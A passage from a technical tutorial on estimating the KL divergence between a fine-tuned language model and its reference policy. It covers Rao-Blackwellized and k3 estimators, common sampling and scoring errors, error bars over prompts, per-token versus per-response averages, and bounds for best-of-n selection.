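Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that its variance is never greater than that of k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, showed that this is not true in general. Two of them, Vieira and Cotterell, also co-wrote the original paper. Taking the conditional mean cannot raise the variance of any single token's term, but it can raise the variance of the sum, which also depends on the covariances between terms. The original proof omits these covariances because one step treats the terms as if they came from independent responses.

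The "yes" or "no" example from the first section is a counterexample. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.9 under π and 0.5 under π_ref. The models agree after "yes" and diverge by 2 nats after "no". Suppose that after "no", π always produces one particular continuation, to which π_ref gives probability e^(−2). Then k1 is 0.588 after "yes" and −1.609 + 2 = 0.391 after "no". The low log-ratio of "no" almost cancels the high log-ratio of its continuation, so the standard deviation of k1 is only 0.06. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator replaces the first token's log-ratio with its mean, 0.368, which removes this cancellation. It gives 0.368 after "yes" and 2.368 after "no", with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both estimators have the correct mean of 0.568.

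This seems to be uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues tested estimators of this type for entropy, KL and several other losses, and found lower variance than with plain sampling in every configuration. In the best case, the gain was equivalent to using 17 times as many samples. As a safeguard, they also propose a weighted combination of k1 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. With the best weight, its variance is never higher than that of k1.

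The Rao-Blackwellized estimator doesn't require sampling more responses. Amini and colleagues note that sampling a token already requires the full next-token distribution, so the asymptotic running time stays the same. But the program has to keep or recompute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position for both models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a response of 1,000 tokens involves 50 million probabilities per model. A less demanding compromise, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls top-k KL, computes the terms for the k most likely tokens exactly and estimates the contribution of the others from a sampled token.

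### The estimators on film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model. The reference model was a version already trained to write IMDB film reviews. They trained it further to write positive reviews, using pairs of its own responses that a sentiment classifier had ranked. They then took 512 reviews from the evaluation set, used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt, and drew 4,000 responses per prompt from the trained model.

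The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation in nats when the estimate uses 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt:

| Estimator | Mean | SD, M = 1 | SD, M = 5 | SD, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, fitted coefficient | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| k3 (coefficient 1) | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

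(The published table seems to have the labels of the two control-variate rows the wrong way round. The rows here follow the paper's text, which attributes the bias and the high variance to a coefficient of 1.)

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator had about half the variance of k1, so it achieved the same precision with about half as many responses. Fitting the coefficient of the control variate brought no visible gain over k1. The standard deviations appear to be for the average over all 512 prompts. If so, and if errors on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation of k1 for one response to one typical prompt was about 0.16 × √512 = 3.6 nats. That is more than half of the divergence, so estimating the divergence on a single prompt takes many more responses per prompt than estimating the average with the same precision.

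k3 worked on a positive prompt, but its standard deviation became extremely large on neutral and negative prompts. After these prompts, the trained model very rarely wrote a negative review, while the reference model often did. When a negative review appeared in the sample, its ratio r was therefore enormous.

Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r. A sample that misses rare responses would also lower the mean. For any set of responses, the average of k3 minus the average of k1 equals the average of r minus 1, so a gap of −0.48 nats means r averaged 0.52 instead of 1. For the policy with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, a sample of 50 responses misses the rarer one 60% of the time, and k3 then gives 0.188 nats instead of 0.637. These results concern k3 for whole responses, so they don't show that the token-level form would have failed as badly.

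### Reasoning trace and answer

A reasoning model writes a trace z before its answer a, and a report has to say which of them counts as the response. Kini and colleagues apply the chain rule to the two parts:

KL(π(z, a|x) ‖ π_ref(z, a|x)) = KL(π(z|x) ‖ π_ref(z|x)) + E_{z∼π} KL(π(a|x, z) ‖ π_ref(a|x, z))

The left side is the divergence of the full text. It equals the divergence of the traces plus the average divergence of the answers once the trace is fixed. The usual procedure gives both terms with no extra computation if the log-ratios before and after the marker that ends the trace are summed and averaged separately.

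Kini and colleagues attribute the large divergences of reasoning models partly to the length of their traces. Formatting can also increase the divergence. If π always opens with a special marker that has a probability of one in a million under the reference, that token alone contributes 13.8 nats. Kini and colleagues scored toxicity, refusals and the other behaviours only on the final answers, so a large divergence in their data may come mostly from text they did not score.

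Users who never see the trace care about the divergence between the answer distributions π(a|x) and π_ref(a|x), each summed over all traces. This divergence is never greater than that of the full text, but it can be larger or smaller than the average divergence with the trace fixed. Suppose that π solves a problem by formula with probability 0.9 and by trial and error with probability 0.1, while the reference uses each method half the time. If both methods lead both models to the same answer, the full text has a divergence of 0.368 nats, but users see no change. If the formula leads both models to "yes" and trial and error leads both to "no", the answers alone have a divergence of 0.368 nats. In both cases, the divergence with the trace fixed is zero.

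Estimating the divergence of the answers alone takes more work, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could precede it. When only a few answers are possible, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", one can draw many responses from each model and compare how often each answer occurs. For longer answers, one has to average the answer's probability over many traces from each model.

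### Common errors and their symptoms

The estimators are valid only if the responses come from exactly the distribution that π's log-probabilities describe. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes k3 for each token, the result on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. The two-response example shows how large the error can be. In each row below, the program scores the responses with π = (0.9, 0.1), so the correct result is 0.368 nats:

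| Where the responses come from | Mean of k1 | Mean of k3 | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| π itself | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1.00 |
| π at temperature 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.171 | 0.61 |
| Always the likeliest response | 0.588 | 0.143 | 0.56 |
| An older policy with 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.511 | 1.267 | 2.78 |

Temperature controls how predictable a model's choices are. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.988 and 0.012. The divergence of this sharpened policy from the reference is 0.627 nats, so the values in the second row are wrong for both the original and sharpened policies. Applying the same temperature to π's probabilities when scoring fixes the error. One check, based on the table, is to compute k1 and k3 on the same responses and compare them. If they differ, either the responses come from the wrong distribution or the sample lacks rare responses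 with a large r. Using the token-level form of k3 makes the second explanation less likely.

Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens make up 95% of the probability at every position, each token is sampled with 1/0.95 times its probability in the model's raw output. Using the raw probabilities therefore understates the divergence by 0.051 nats per token, or about 10 nats over 200 tokens. Using the rescaled probabilities corrects k1 but not k3, because π can no longer produce everything that π_ref can. If top-p leaves only the favoured response in the example, k1 gives the correct value of 0.693 nats, but k3 gives 0.193.

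Most programs also stop a response at a maximum length. The sum of the log-ratios then estimates the divergence of the text up to that point, which can't exceed that of the complete response. Signs of this problem are many responses at exactly the maximum length and an estimate that rises when the limit is raised. Discarding the unfinished responses makes the estimate worse, because the rest are no longer a fair sample from π.

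Failure to score the end marker is harder to spot. If two models write the same words but π stops after the first sentence with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.5, that decision contributes 0.368 nats. A program that scores only the visible words omits this contribution. If the estimate is small but the two models' responses clearly differ in length, it is worth checking that the program scores the end marker.

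Training logs often contain samples from an older policy because, as Yao and colleagues note, a training program often changes the model while it is still working through a batch of responses. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log-ratio of each response by the weight π(y|x)/π_old(y|x). In the last row of the table, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the weighted mean of k1 is again 0.368. For long responses the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes very noisy, so it is better to draw new responses for a final measurement. Amini and colleagues also found that popular training libraries put π_old instead of π inside the logarithm, so the logged figure omits KL(π‖π_old).

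The average of k1 can be negative even when the sampling and scoring are correct. For the policy with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the average over ten responses is negative 37% of the time. Replacing negative averages with zero would bias the estimate upwards. But if the average stays several standard errors below zero as the sample grows, something is wrong with the sampling or the scoring, as in the last row of the table.

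Rounding becomes a problem when the two models are almost identical. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that rounding the two log-probabilities separately can erase a small difference between them. In the Rao-Blackwellized sum, positive and negative terms also nearly cancel, and the rounding errors can exceed the small remainder. Amos fixes the sum by replacing each token's log-ratio with its k3 value, which makes every term non-negative without changing the total. His examples use 32-bit numbers, and the errors are worse in the 16-bit formats common in language models. A quick test of the whole procedure is to measure a model against itself, which should give zero.

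### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training requires more than the value of the divergence. The program changes the model's weights along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest, and an unbiased estimate of D(x) may give a biased estimate of its gradient. The correct gradient is

∇D(x) = E_{y∼π} [ℓ ∇log π(y|x)],

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the weights. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate its formula. With k1 in the loss, the derivative is ∇log π(y|x). Its mean is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty contributes only noise. The derivative of k2 is ℓ ∇log π(y|x), which has exactly the right mean although the value of k2 is biased, as *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*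 (2025) points out. The derivative of k3 has the mean gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, was often unstable with k1 in the loss, and collapsed partly or completely with k3 in the reward at every penalty weight. The common choice, k3 in the loss, was also stable but gave worse models. At a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions.

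The right place for the penalty also depends on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues put it in the reward when training three Qwen3 models with GRPO, and all three runs collapsed. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so a penalty inside the reward changes the scale of the rest of the reward. They avoid this by adding the log-ratios after the division.

Reducing noise in the gradient can also help. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a Rao-Blackwellized gradient and 18 with the plain one, using a range of penalty weights. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model beats on both reward and divergence. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellized gradient made up 76% of this front, and 95% of the part below 5 nats. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable gain from the same method in a different kind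 of training. The most stable choice there was to differentiate each exact next-token divergence separately, even though this ignores a token's effect on later contexts.

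## Combining the prompts into one figure with an error bar

To estimate D^μ, one draws n prompts from μ, draws K responses to each from π, and scores them in the same way as for a single prompt. Write ℓ_ij for the log-ratio of response j to prompt i. The log-ratios are averaged within each prompt, and the results are then averaged over the prompts:

D̄_i = (1/K) Σ_j ℓ_ij

D̂ = (1/n) Σ_i D̄_i

The estimate D̂ is unbiased for any n and K, including K = 1. Averaging within each prompt before averaging across prompts matters when some prompts have more responses than others, because pooling all the responses would give those prompts extra weight and change μ.

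### Two sources of error

The average for one prompt can differ from D^μ because the prompt has an unusual divergence or because its K responses happen to be unusual:

D̄_i − D^μ = [D(x_i) − D^μ] + [D̄_i − D(x_i)]

The last bracket has a mean of zero for every prompt, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add. Let σ_b² be the variance of D(x) between prompts, and σ_w² the variance of the log-ratios within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Averaging K responses divides σ_w² by K, and averaging n independent prompts divides the whole by n:

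Var(D̂) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK)

This decomposition is an instance of the law of total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses it for benchmark scores, with questions in place of prompts and repeated answers in place of responses.

Suppose that σ_b is 5 nats, σ_w is 10 nats, and there is enough computing time for 1,000 responses. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

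| Prompts (n) | Responses per prompt (K) | σ_b²/n | σ_w²/(nK) | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |

The response term depends only on the total number of responses, so it is the same in every row. The prompt term depends only on the number of prompts, n. Even infinitely many responses to the same ten prompts would leave a standard error of 1.58 nats. If every response takes the same amount of compute, it is therefore best to sample one response each from as many prompts as possible.

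A better single-prompt estimator reduces only σ_w. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator roughly halved σ_w² on film reviews. Halving σ_w² lowers the standard error from 0.35 to 0.27 nats with 1,000 prompts, but only from 1.61 to 1.60 nats with ten.

### When a new prompt costs more than another response

Prompts are not always cheap. An expert may have to write them, and a model has to process a long document before it can answer a question about it, while further responses can reuse that work. Let c_p be the cost of adding a prompt and c_r the cost of each response. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_p + K c_r) prompts, and the variance becomes

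Var(D̂) = (c_p + K c_r)(σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on K: K c_r σ_b², which grows with K, and c_p σ_w²/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

K* = (σ_w/σ_b) √(c_p/c_r),

or 1 if the formula gives less than 1. In the example, σ_w/σ_b is 2. If a new prompt costs as much as four responses, the best K is 4. A budget worth 1,000 responses then buys 125 prompts with four responses each, for a standard error of 0.63 nats. With one response per prompt it would be 0.79. The exact choice isn't critical, since any K from 2 to 8 keeps the standard error at or below 0.67.

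Tang and colleagues, whose bound for changing the prompt distribution appeared earlier, derive the same rule for the full training objective. They also give a rule that doesn't require the two variances, K* = (c_p/c_r)^(2/3), again with a minimum of 1. This rule minimises 1/√n + 1/√(nK), the form of their worst-case error bound. When c_p/c_r = 4, it gives about 2.5 responses per prompt. It is a reasonable starting point, but a small pilot study gives the variances needed for the more precise rule.

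The pilot needs at least two responses per prompt. The sample variance of the log-ratios within each prompt, averaged over prompts, estimates σ_w². The variance of the prompt averages D̄_i estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/K, so subtracting the estimate of σ_w²/K gives an estimate of σ_b². In the example, a pilot with two responses per prompt should give a variance of about 75 between the prompt averages, so the estimate of σ_b² should be about 75 − 100/2 = 25.

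When a benchmark limits the number of prompts, it helps to sample more responses per prompt until σ_w²/K is small compared with σ_b², as Miller advises for repeated answers. In the example, going from one response to four cuts the variance by 60%, and the reduction can't exceed 80% however many responses are sampled. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For a divergence, lowering it would replace π with a different policy.

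### Computing the standard error over prompts

The standard error comes from the spread of the n prompt averages:

SE = √( Σ_i (D̄_i − D̂)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The spread of the D̄_i already contains both kinds of error, so there is no need to estimate σ_b and σ_w separately. The formula therefore works even with a single response per prompt.

A common mistake is to treat all nK log-ratios as independent draws and divide their standard deviation by √(nK). In the example, this gives about 0.35 nats in every row of the table, but the true standard errors of the last two designs are 0.59 and 1.61. Responses to one prompt share that prompt's divergence, so the hundredth response to a prompt adds much less information about D^μ than a response to a new prompt. Miller calls the pooled calculation inconsistent for this reason and computes the standard error from the average score on each question.

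Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

The pooled calculation understates the variance by a factor called the design effect. Here ρ is 0.2, so the factor is 2.8 for ten responses per prompt and 20.8 for a hundred. With a hundred responses, the standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 4.6, the square root of 20.8, which is the ratio of 1.61 to 0.35.

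The prompts may also come in groups, such as translations of one question or the same request under several system prompts. The group is then the independent unit. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, adjusting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large as treating the questions as independent. Adjusted standard errors still tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. With ten independent prompts, a 95% interval should extend at least 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96.

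#### A fixed list of prompts

All this assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone interested only in a specific set of questions needs to measure only the noise from generating answers. If a company wants the average divergence on just its ten standard customer requests, the prompt term disappears. With a hundred responses to each request, the standard error is 0.32 nats for those ten requests and 1.61 nats for customer requests in general.

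The error bars in Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment seem to reflect only variation in the responses. With ten times as many responses per prompt, the standard deviation of k1 fell by a factor of about √10, as expected if the prompts stayed the same. These error bars are suitable for comparing estimators, but they don't include the uncertainty about how the results would change with other film reviews.

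#### Several kinds of prompts

If a report gives each kind of prompt its own average, the error bars combine along with the averages. For shares w_c of the total and standard errors SE_c,

SE = √( Σ_c w_c² SE_c² )

In the earlier example, safety prompts make up 1% of a test set and 10% of use. Suppose the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 20 nats among safety prompts and 1 nat among the rest. A test set of 1,000 prompts contains ten safety prompts, so the standard error for the divergence in use is 0.1 × 20/√10 = 0.63 nats, nearly all of it from those ten prompts. With 500 prompts of each kind, the standard error would be 0.10 nats. A developer who plans to reweight the results should therefore collect extra prompts of the rare, variable kind.

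#### Two models on the same prompts

When two fine-tuned models answer the same prompts, the standard error of the difference between their divergences should be computed from the per-prompt differences. Prompts that move one model far often move the other far too, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. Suppose both models have the σ_b and σ_w of the example and their per-prompt divergences have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 prompts and ten responses per prompt from each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 nats, compared with 0.84 nats when the pairing is ignored.

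Pairing reduces only the prompt term, so response noise makes up a larger share of the total and increasing K helps more. Wang compared benchmark scores across many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, the noise from generating answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging over repeated answers lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Wang measured scores, not divergences, so a pilot study should check whether the same holds for the KL.

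### Worst-case bounds and clipping

The standard error is itself an estimate, and a few extreme log-ratios can make it unreliable. Tang and colleagues avoid estimating variances by assuming that the program clips each log-ratio at a threshold τ: any value above τ becomes τ, and any value below −τ becomes −τ. Training programs sometimes do this to keep rare, extreme responses from destabilising the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the clipped log-ratios is then within

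2τ [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ]

of its expected value. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean. One application covers the responses with the prompts held fixed and gives the term with nK. The other covers the choice of prompts and gives the term with n alone. Since K doesn't appear in the prompt term, Tang and colleagues conclude that even perfect knowledge of the divergence on each sampled prompt can't make up for having too few prompts.

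The bound holds at any sample size, but it is very loose. For τ = 50 nats and 95% confidence, it allows errors of 9.4, 19.5 and 51.5 nats for the three designs in the table, while 1.96 standard errors are 0.7, 1.2 and 3.2 nats. The bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on n and K than as an error bar.

Clipping also changes what the average estimates. Suppose 99% of the responses to a prompt have a log-ratio of 2 nats and 1% have a log-ratio of 200. The divergence is 3.98 nats, but with clipping at 50 nats the average tends to 2.48. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias of 1.5 nats. Tang and colleagues show that the bias is at most the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. This bound depends on neither n nor K.

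Clipping can bias the result in either direction. In the two-response example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, clipping at 1 nat changes only the negative log-ratio, from −1.609 to −1, and raises the result from 0.368 to 0.429 nats. For long responses, the upper limit is usually the greater problem. Clipping at 50 nats would have capped every entry in Kini and colleagues' table at 50 nats and hidden most of the difference between the GRPO model's 346 nats and the SFT model's 474 on toxicity prompts.

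Tang and colleagues choose τ by balancing this bias against the sampling error in their bound. Their rule sets τ so that the share of clipped responses is twice the expression in square brackets. For 1,000 prompts with one response each, the rule clips 19% of the responses, and reducing that share to 1% would take about 350,000 prompts. For ten prompts with a hundred responses each, the rule sets τ to zero, which clips every log-ratio to zero. The rule may be useful for stabilising training, but a measurement of the divergence should use unclipped log-ratios.

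### Per response or per token

An "average KL" can also be an average over tokens instead of responses. Suppose that one prompt leads to a response of 10 tokens with a divergence of 1 nat, and another to a response of 1,000 tokens with a divergence of 20 nats. At least four averages are in use:

| Average | Calculation | Result (nats) | Share from the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | (1 + 20)/2 | 10.5 | 95% |
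| Mean of per-token rates | (1/10 + 20/1,000)/2 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Pooled per token | (1 + 20)/(10 + 1,000) | 0.021 | 95% |
| Per token of a fixed length of 1,000 | (1 + 20)/(2 × 1,000) | 0.0105 | 95% |

Only the per-response average estimates D^μ. The mean of per-token rates gives responses equal weight regardless of length, so if one response is a hundred times as long as another, each token of the short one counts a hundred times as much. The pooled rate weights every token equally, so the long response gets 99% of the weight.

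The pooled rate is the per-response average divided by the mean length, so multiplying it by the mean length recovers D^μ: 0.0208 × 505 = 10.5 nats. Multiplying the mean of per-token rates by the mean length gives 30.3 nats, which is wrong. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for training losses. Dividing by the total number of tokens only rescales the expected loss, while dividing each response's loss by its own length changes the responses' relative weights.

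Rescaling to a per-token figure is harmless only if the mean response length stays the same. A model with 0.02 nats per token and 200-token responses has a divergence of 4 nats per response, while a model with 0.01 nats per token and 1,000-token responses has a divergence of 10 nats, so the per-token and per-response figures rank the two models in opposite orders. A model can also lower its per-token figure by adding text on which it agrees with the reference, but this never lowers the divergence of the whole response.

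Per-token averages still have advantages in training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training a model to answer from documents in another language, notes that a penalty summed over tokens grows with response length and can push the model towards short outputs. Averaging over tokens makes it easier to use the same penalty weight across datasets. But the penalty is then no longer β D(x), so the formula for the optimal policy π* doesn't apply to it.

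The result also depends on which tokens the program counts. Zhang includes the end marker but excludes the prompt, the output of external tools, and padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. If the program padded the short response to 1,000 tokens and counted the padding, the pooled rate would fall from 0.021 to 0.0105 nats.

### Reading a figure with no stated convention

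Not all papers state which convention they use. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) uses "sequence-mean–token-mean" for an average over the tokens of each response followed by an average over responses. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, report an average per-token KL on training documents but don't specify whether long documents count for more. The choice makes little difference if the documents have similar lengths. In a worked example of training losses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where one response is twice as long as the other, the two conventions give 2.35 and 2.2.

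Training logs have the same ambiguity. The documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used training program, describes its logged "kl" only as an average over the generated responses. The formula on the same page applies to a single token, so the logged value is probably per token, but it remains unclear how the program weights responses of different lengths. The page also lists training losses that divide by each response's length, by the total number of tokens, or by a constant, and the logged average may not use the same convention as the loss.

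For responses of several hundred tokens, a figure of 0.05 is probably per token and a figure of 50 is almost certainly per response. If a paper gives a per-token figure and the mean response length, their product is D^μ only if the figure is a pooled rate. If it is a mean of per-token rates, D^μ can only be narrowed to a range, from the rate times the shortest length to the rate times the longest. In the two-response example, that range is 0.6 to 60 nats. If the code is public, the denominator of the average shows which kind of figure the paper reports.

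## Measuring best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. From here on, n is the number of responses drawn for one prompt, not the number of prompts. This method doesn't supply the response probabilities needed to compute log-ratios. Selection leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so running the model over the returned response gives π_ref(y|x). A program that used this value for both policies would report a divergence of zero on every prompt.

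The missing probability depends on how the response ranks among all the others. Write F(y) for the probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, then y wins when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower:

π^(n)(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Calculating F⁻(y) exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all responses with a lower reward than y, which is computationally demanding. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates it as the share of sampled reference responses that score lower than y. The logarithm of that share is too low on average, though the error vanishes as the sample grows. The sample has to be very large when n is large. With n = 1,000, the winner typically outscores about 99.9% of reference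 responses, and an error of 0.001 in F⁻ changes the log-ratio by about one nat.

### The formula log n − (n − 1)/n

A widely used formula avoids these probabilities altogether. Suppose that a prompt has so many possible responses that each one has a negligible probability. Let the rank u of a response be the share of the reference policy's responses that it outscores. The rank of a single response from π_ref is then uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n, so its density is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). Selection depends on the responses only through their ranks, so the log-ratio of the returned response is

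log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) log u.

Integration by parts gives the mean of log u under the density of the winning rank:

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log u du = −1/n

The mean log-ratio, and therefore the divergence, is

D(x) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.636 nats for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16, 3.175 for n = 64 and 5.909 for n = 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an early account of the formula, explains that log n is a natural first guess because best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence grows slowly with n and would reach 10 nats at an n of about 60,000.

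The result depends on neither the prompt nor the size of the rewards. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the divergence in this continuous limit is the same for every prompt. Its average is therefore the same for any choice of μ, and the estimate has no sampling error from the prompts. The divergence of the KL-regularised optimum π*, by contrast, varies with the rewards even in this limit.

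### Why the formula is only an upper bound for text

The derivation requires a distribution without point masses, a condition that OpenAI stated. But a language model gives every response it can produce a positive probability. Several later papers nevertheless used the formula as the exact divergence for language models. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a fair coin. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, and the reward prefers the first. Best-of-n returns the second only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2^(−n). The true divergence is therefore

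log 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit:

| n | Formula (nats) | Fair coin, true value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 |

The chain rule explains the difference. A response with probability π_ref(y|x) covers an interval of ranks of that width. In the coin example, the preferred response covers all ranks from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives the divergence of the winning rank, but the returned text reveals only which interval the rank fell into. The formula therefore equals D(x) plus the divergence of the winning rank within its interval from a uniform distribution, averaged over the returned responses. That second part can't be negative, so for every prompt

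D(x) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Since the right side is the same for all prompts, it also bounds D^μ for any prompt distribution.

Beirami and colleagues assumed that a prompt has finitely many responses and that no two have the same reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to infinite response sets and to rewards with ties. In the proof, the winning reward is an increasing function of the largest of n exponential random variables. The divergence of that maximum from a single exponential variable is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and applying the same function to both variables cannot increase it. Theoretical work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) now uses the formula as an inequality.

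Mroueh also bounds the forward KL by n − 1 − log n. For n = 16, the bound is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.835 for the reverse KL. The bound is exact in the continuous limit, where best-of-n makes low-ranked responses extremely rare without removing them.

#### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n − 1) Σ_y π_ref(y|x)².

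The sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the prompt are identical. One can estimate it from the share of identical pairs in a sample of responses. For n = 16, a collision probability below 1 in 48,000 guarantees that the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats. For n = 1,000, the same guarantee requires a probability below about 1 in 200 million. Essays and long explanations should easily meet the n = 16 condition, but one-word answers will not. When collisions are common, the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful. For the coin at n = 16, it allows an error of 240 nats, while the actual error is 1.14 nats.

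The error grows without limit as n increases if the reference policy gives the highest-scoring response a fixed positive probability, ε_max. Selection multiplies this response's probability by the largest factor, which cannot exceed 1/ε_max because a probability cannot exceed 1. D(x) is therefore at most log(1/ε_max) for any n, and the formula is too high by at least log(n·ε_max) − (n − 1)/n. For example, if the reference policy gives the highest-scoring response 90% of the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.105 nats, but the formula gives 5.909 nats at n = 1,000.

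The true divergence can also stay nearly level over a wide range of n and then rise. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, a prompt has five possible responses. The best has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common responses, and the divergence is 1.41 nats. At n = 1,000 it is 1.82 nats. Once n is far above 10,000, best-of-n almost always returns the rare response, and the divergence approaches log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

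### Estimating the divergence from the returned response

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the returned response. It takes four steps:

1. Draw n responses from π_ref and select the one with the highest reward.
2. Compute its probability under the reference policy, ε = π_ref(y|x), from the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Calculate d_n(ε) with the formula below.
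4. Repeat with new batches of n responses, and average the results.

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε]

The formula treats the returned response as the best one possible, so it covers the ranks from 1 − ε to 1. Best-of-n returns this response if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The second term is this probability times the response's log-ratio. The first term covers the ranks below 1 − ε and treats them as continuous, as in the original derivation.

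For the coin with n = 4, ε is 0.5 whichever response wins. The first term is −0.090 and the second is 0.589, so d_4(0.5) is 0.499 nats. The true value is 0.459, and the original formula gives 0.636. At n = 16, the estimator agrees with the true value to three decimal places. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, d_n(ε) nearly equals the original formula. For a long response, ε may be too small for the computer to represent, in which case the program should use the original formula.

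Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n(ε) is an upper bound on D(x) if ε is the probability of the best response. In practice nobody knows which response is best, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned response. They conjecture, without proof, that the estimator's average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases support this. Averaging log[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε] instead gives a proven upper bound, but for open-ended prompts it is close to log n, which is nearly one nat too high. The original formula is the better bound for those prompts, and an analyst can use whichever of the two is lower on each prompt.

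The estimate is noisy if a rare, high-scoring response appears in some batches and not in others. Each value of d_n(ε) lies between zero and the value of the original formula, so its standard deviation is at most half that value, which is 0.92 nats for n = 16 and 2.95 nats for n = 1,000. With 100 batches, the standard error is at most 0.09 and 0.30 nats, respectively. Beirami and colleagues state that a number of batches proportional to log n · log(1/δ) guarantees a standard deviation below δ, but this is too optimistic because the standard deviation of an average falls only with the square root of the number of batches. One batch per prompt is usually enough when averaging over many prompts, as with ordinary log-ratios.

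#### Tests on a language model

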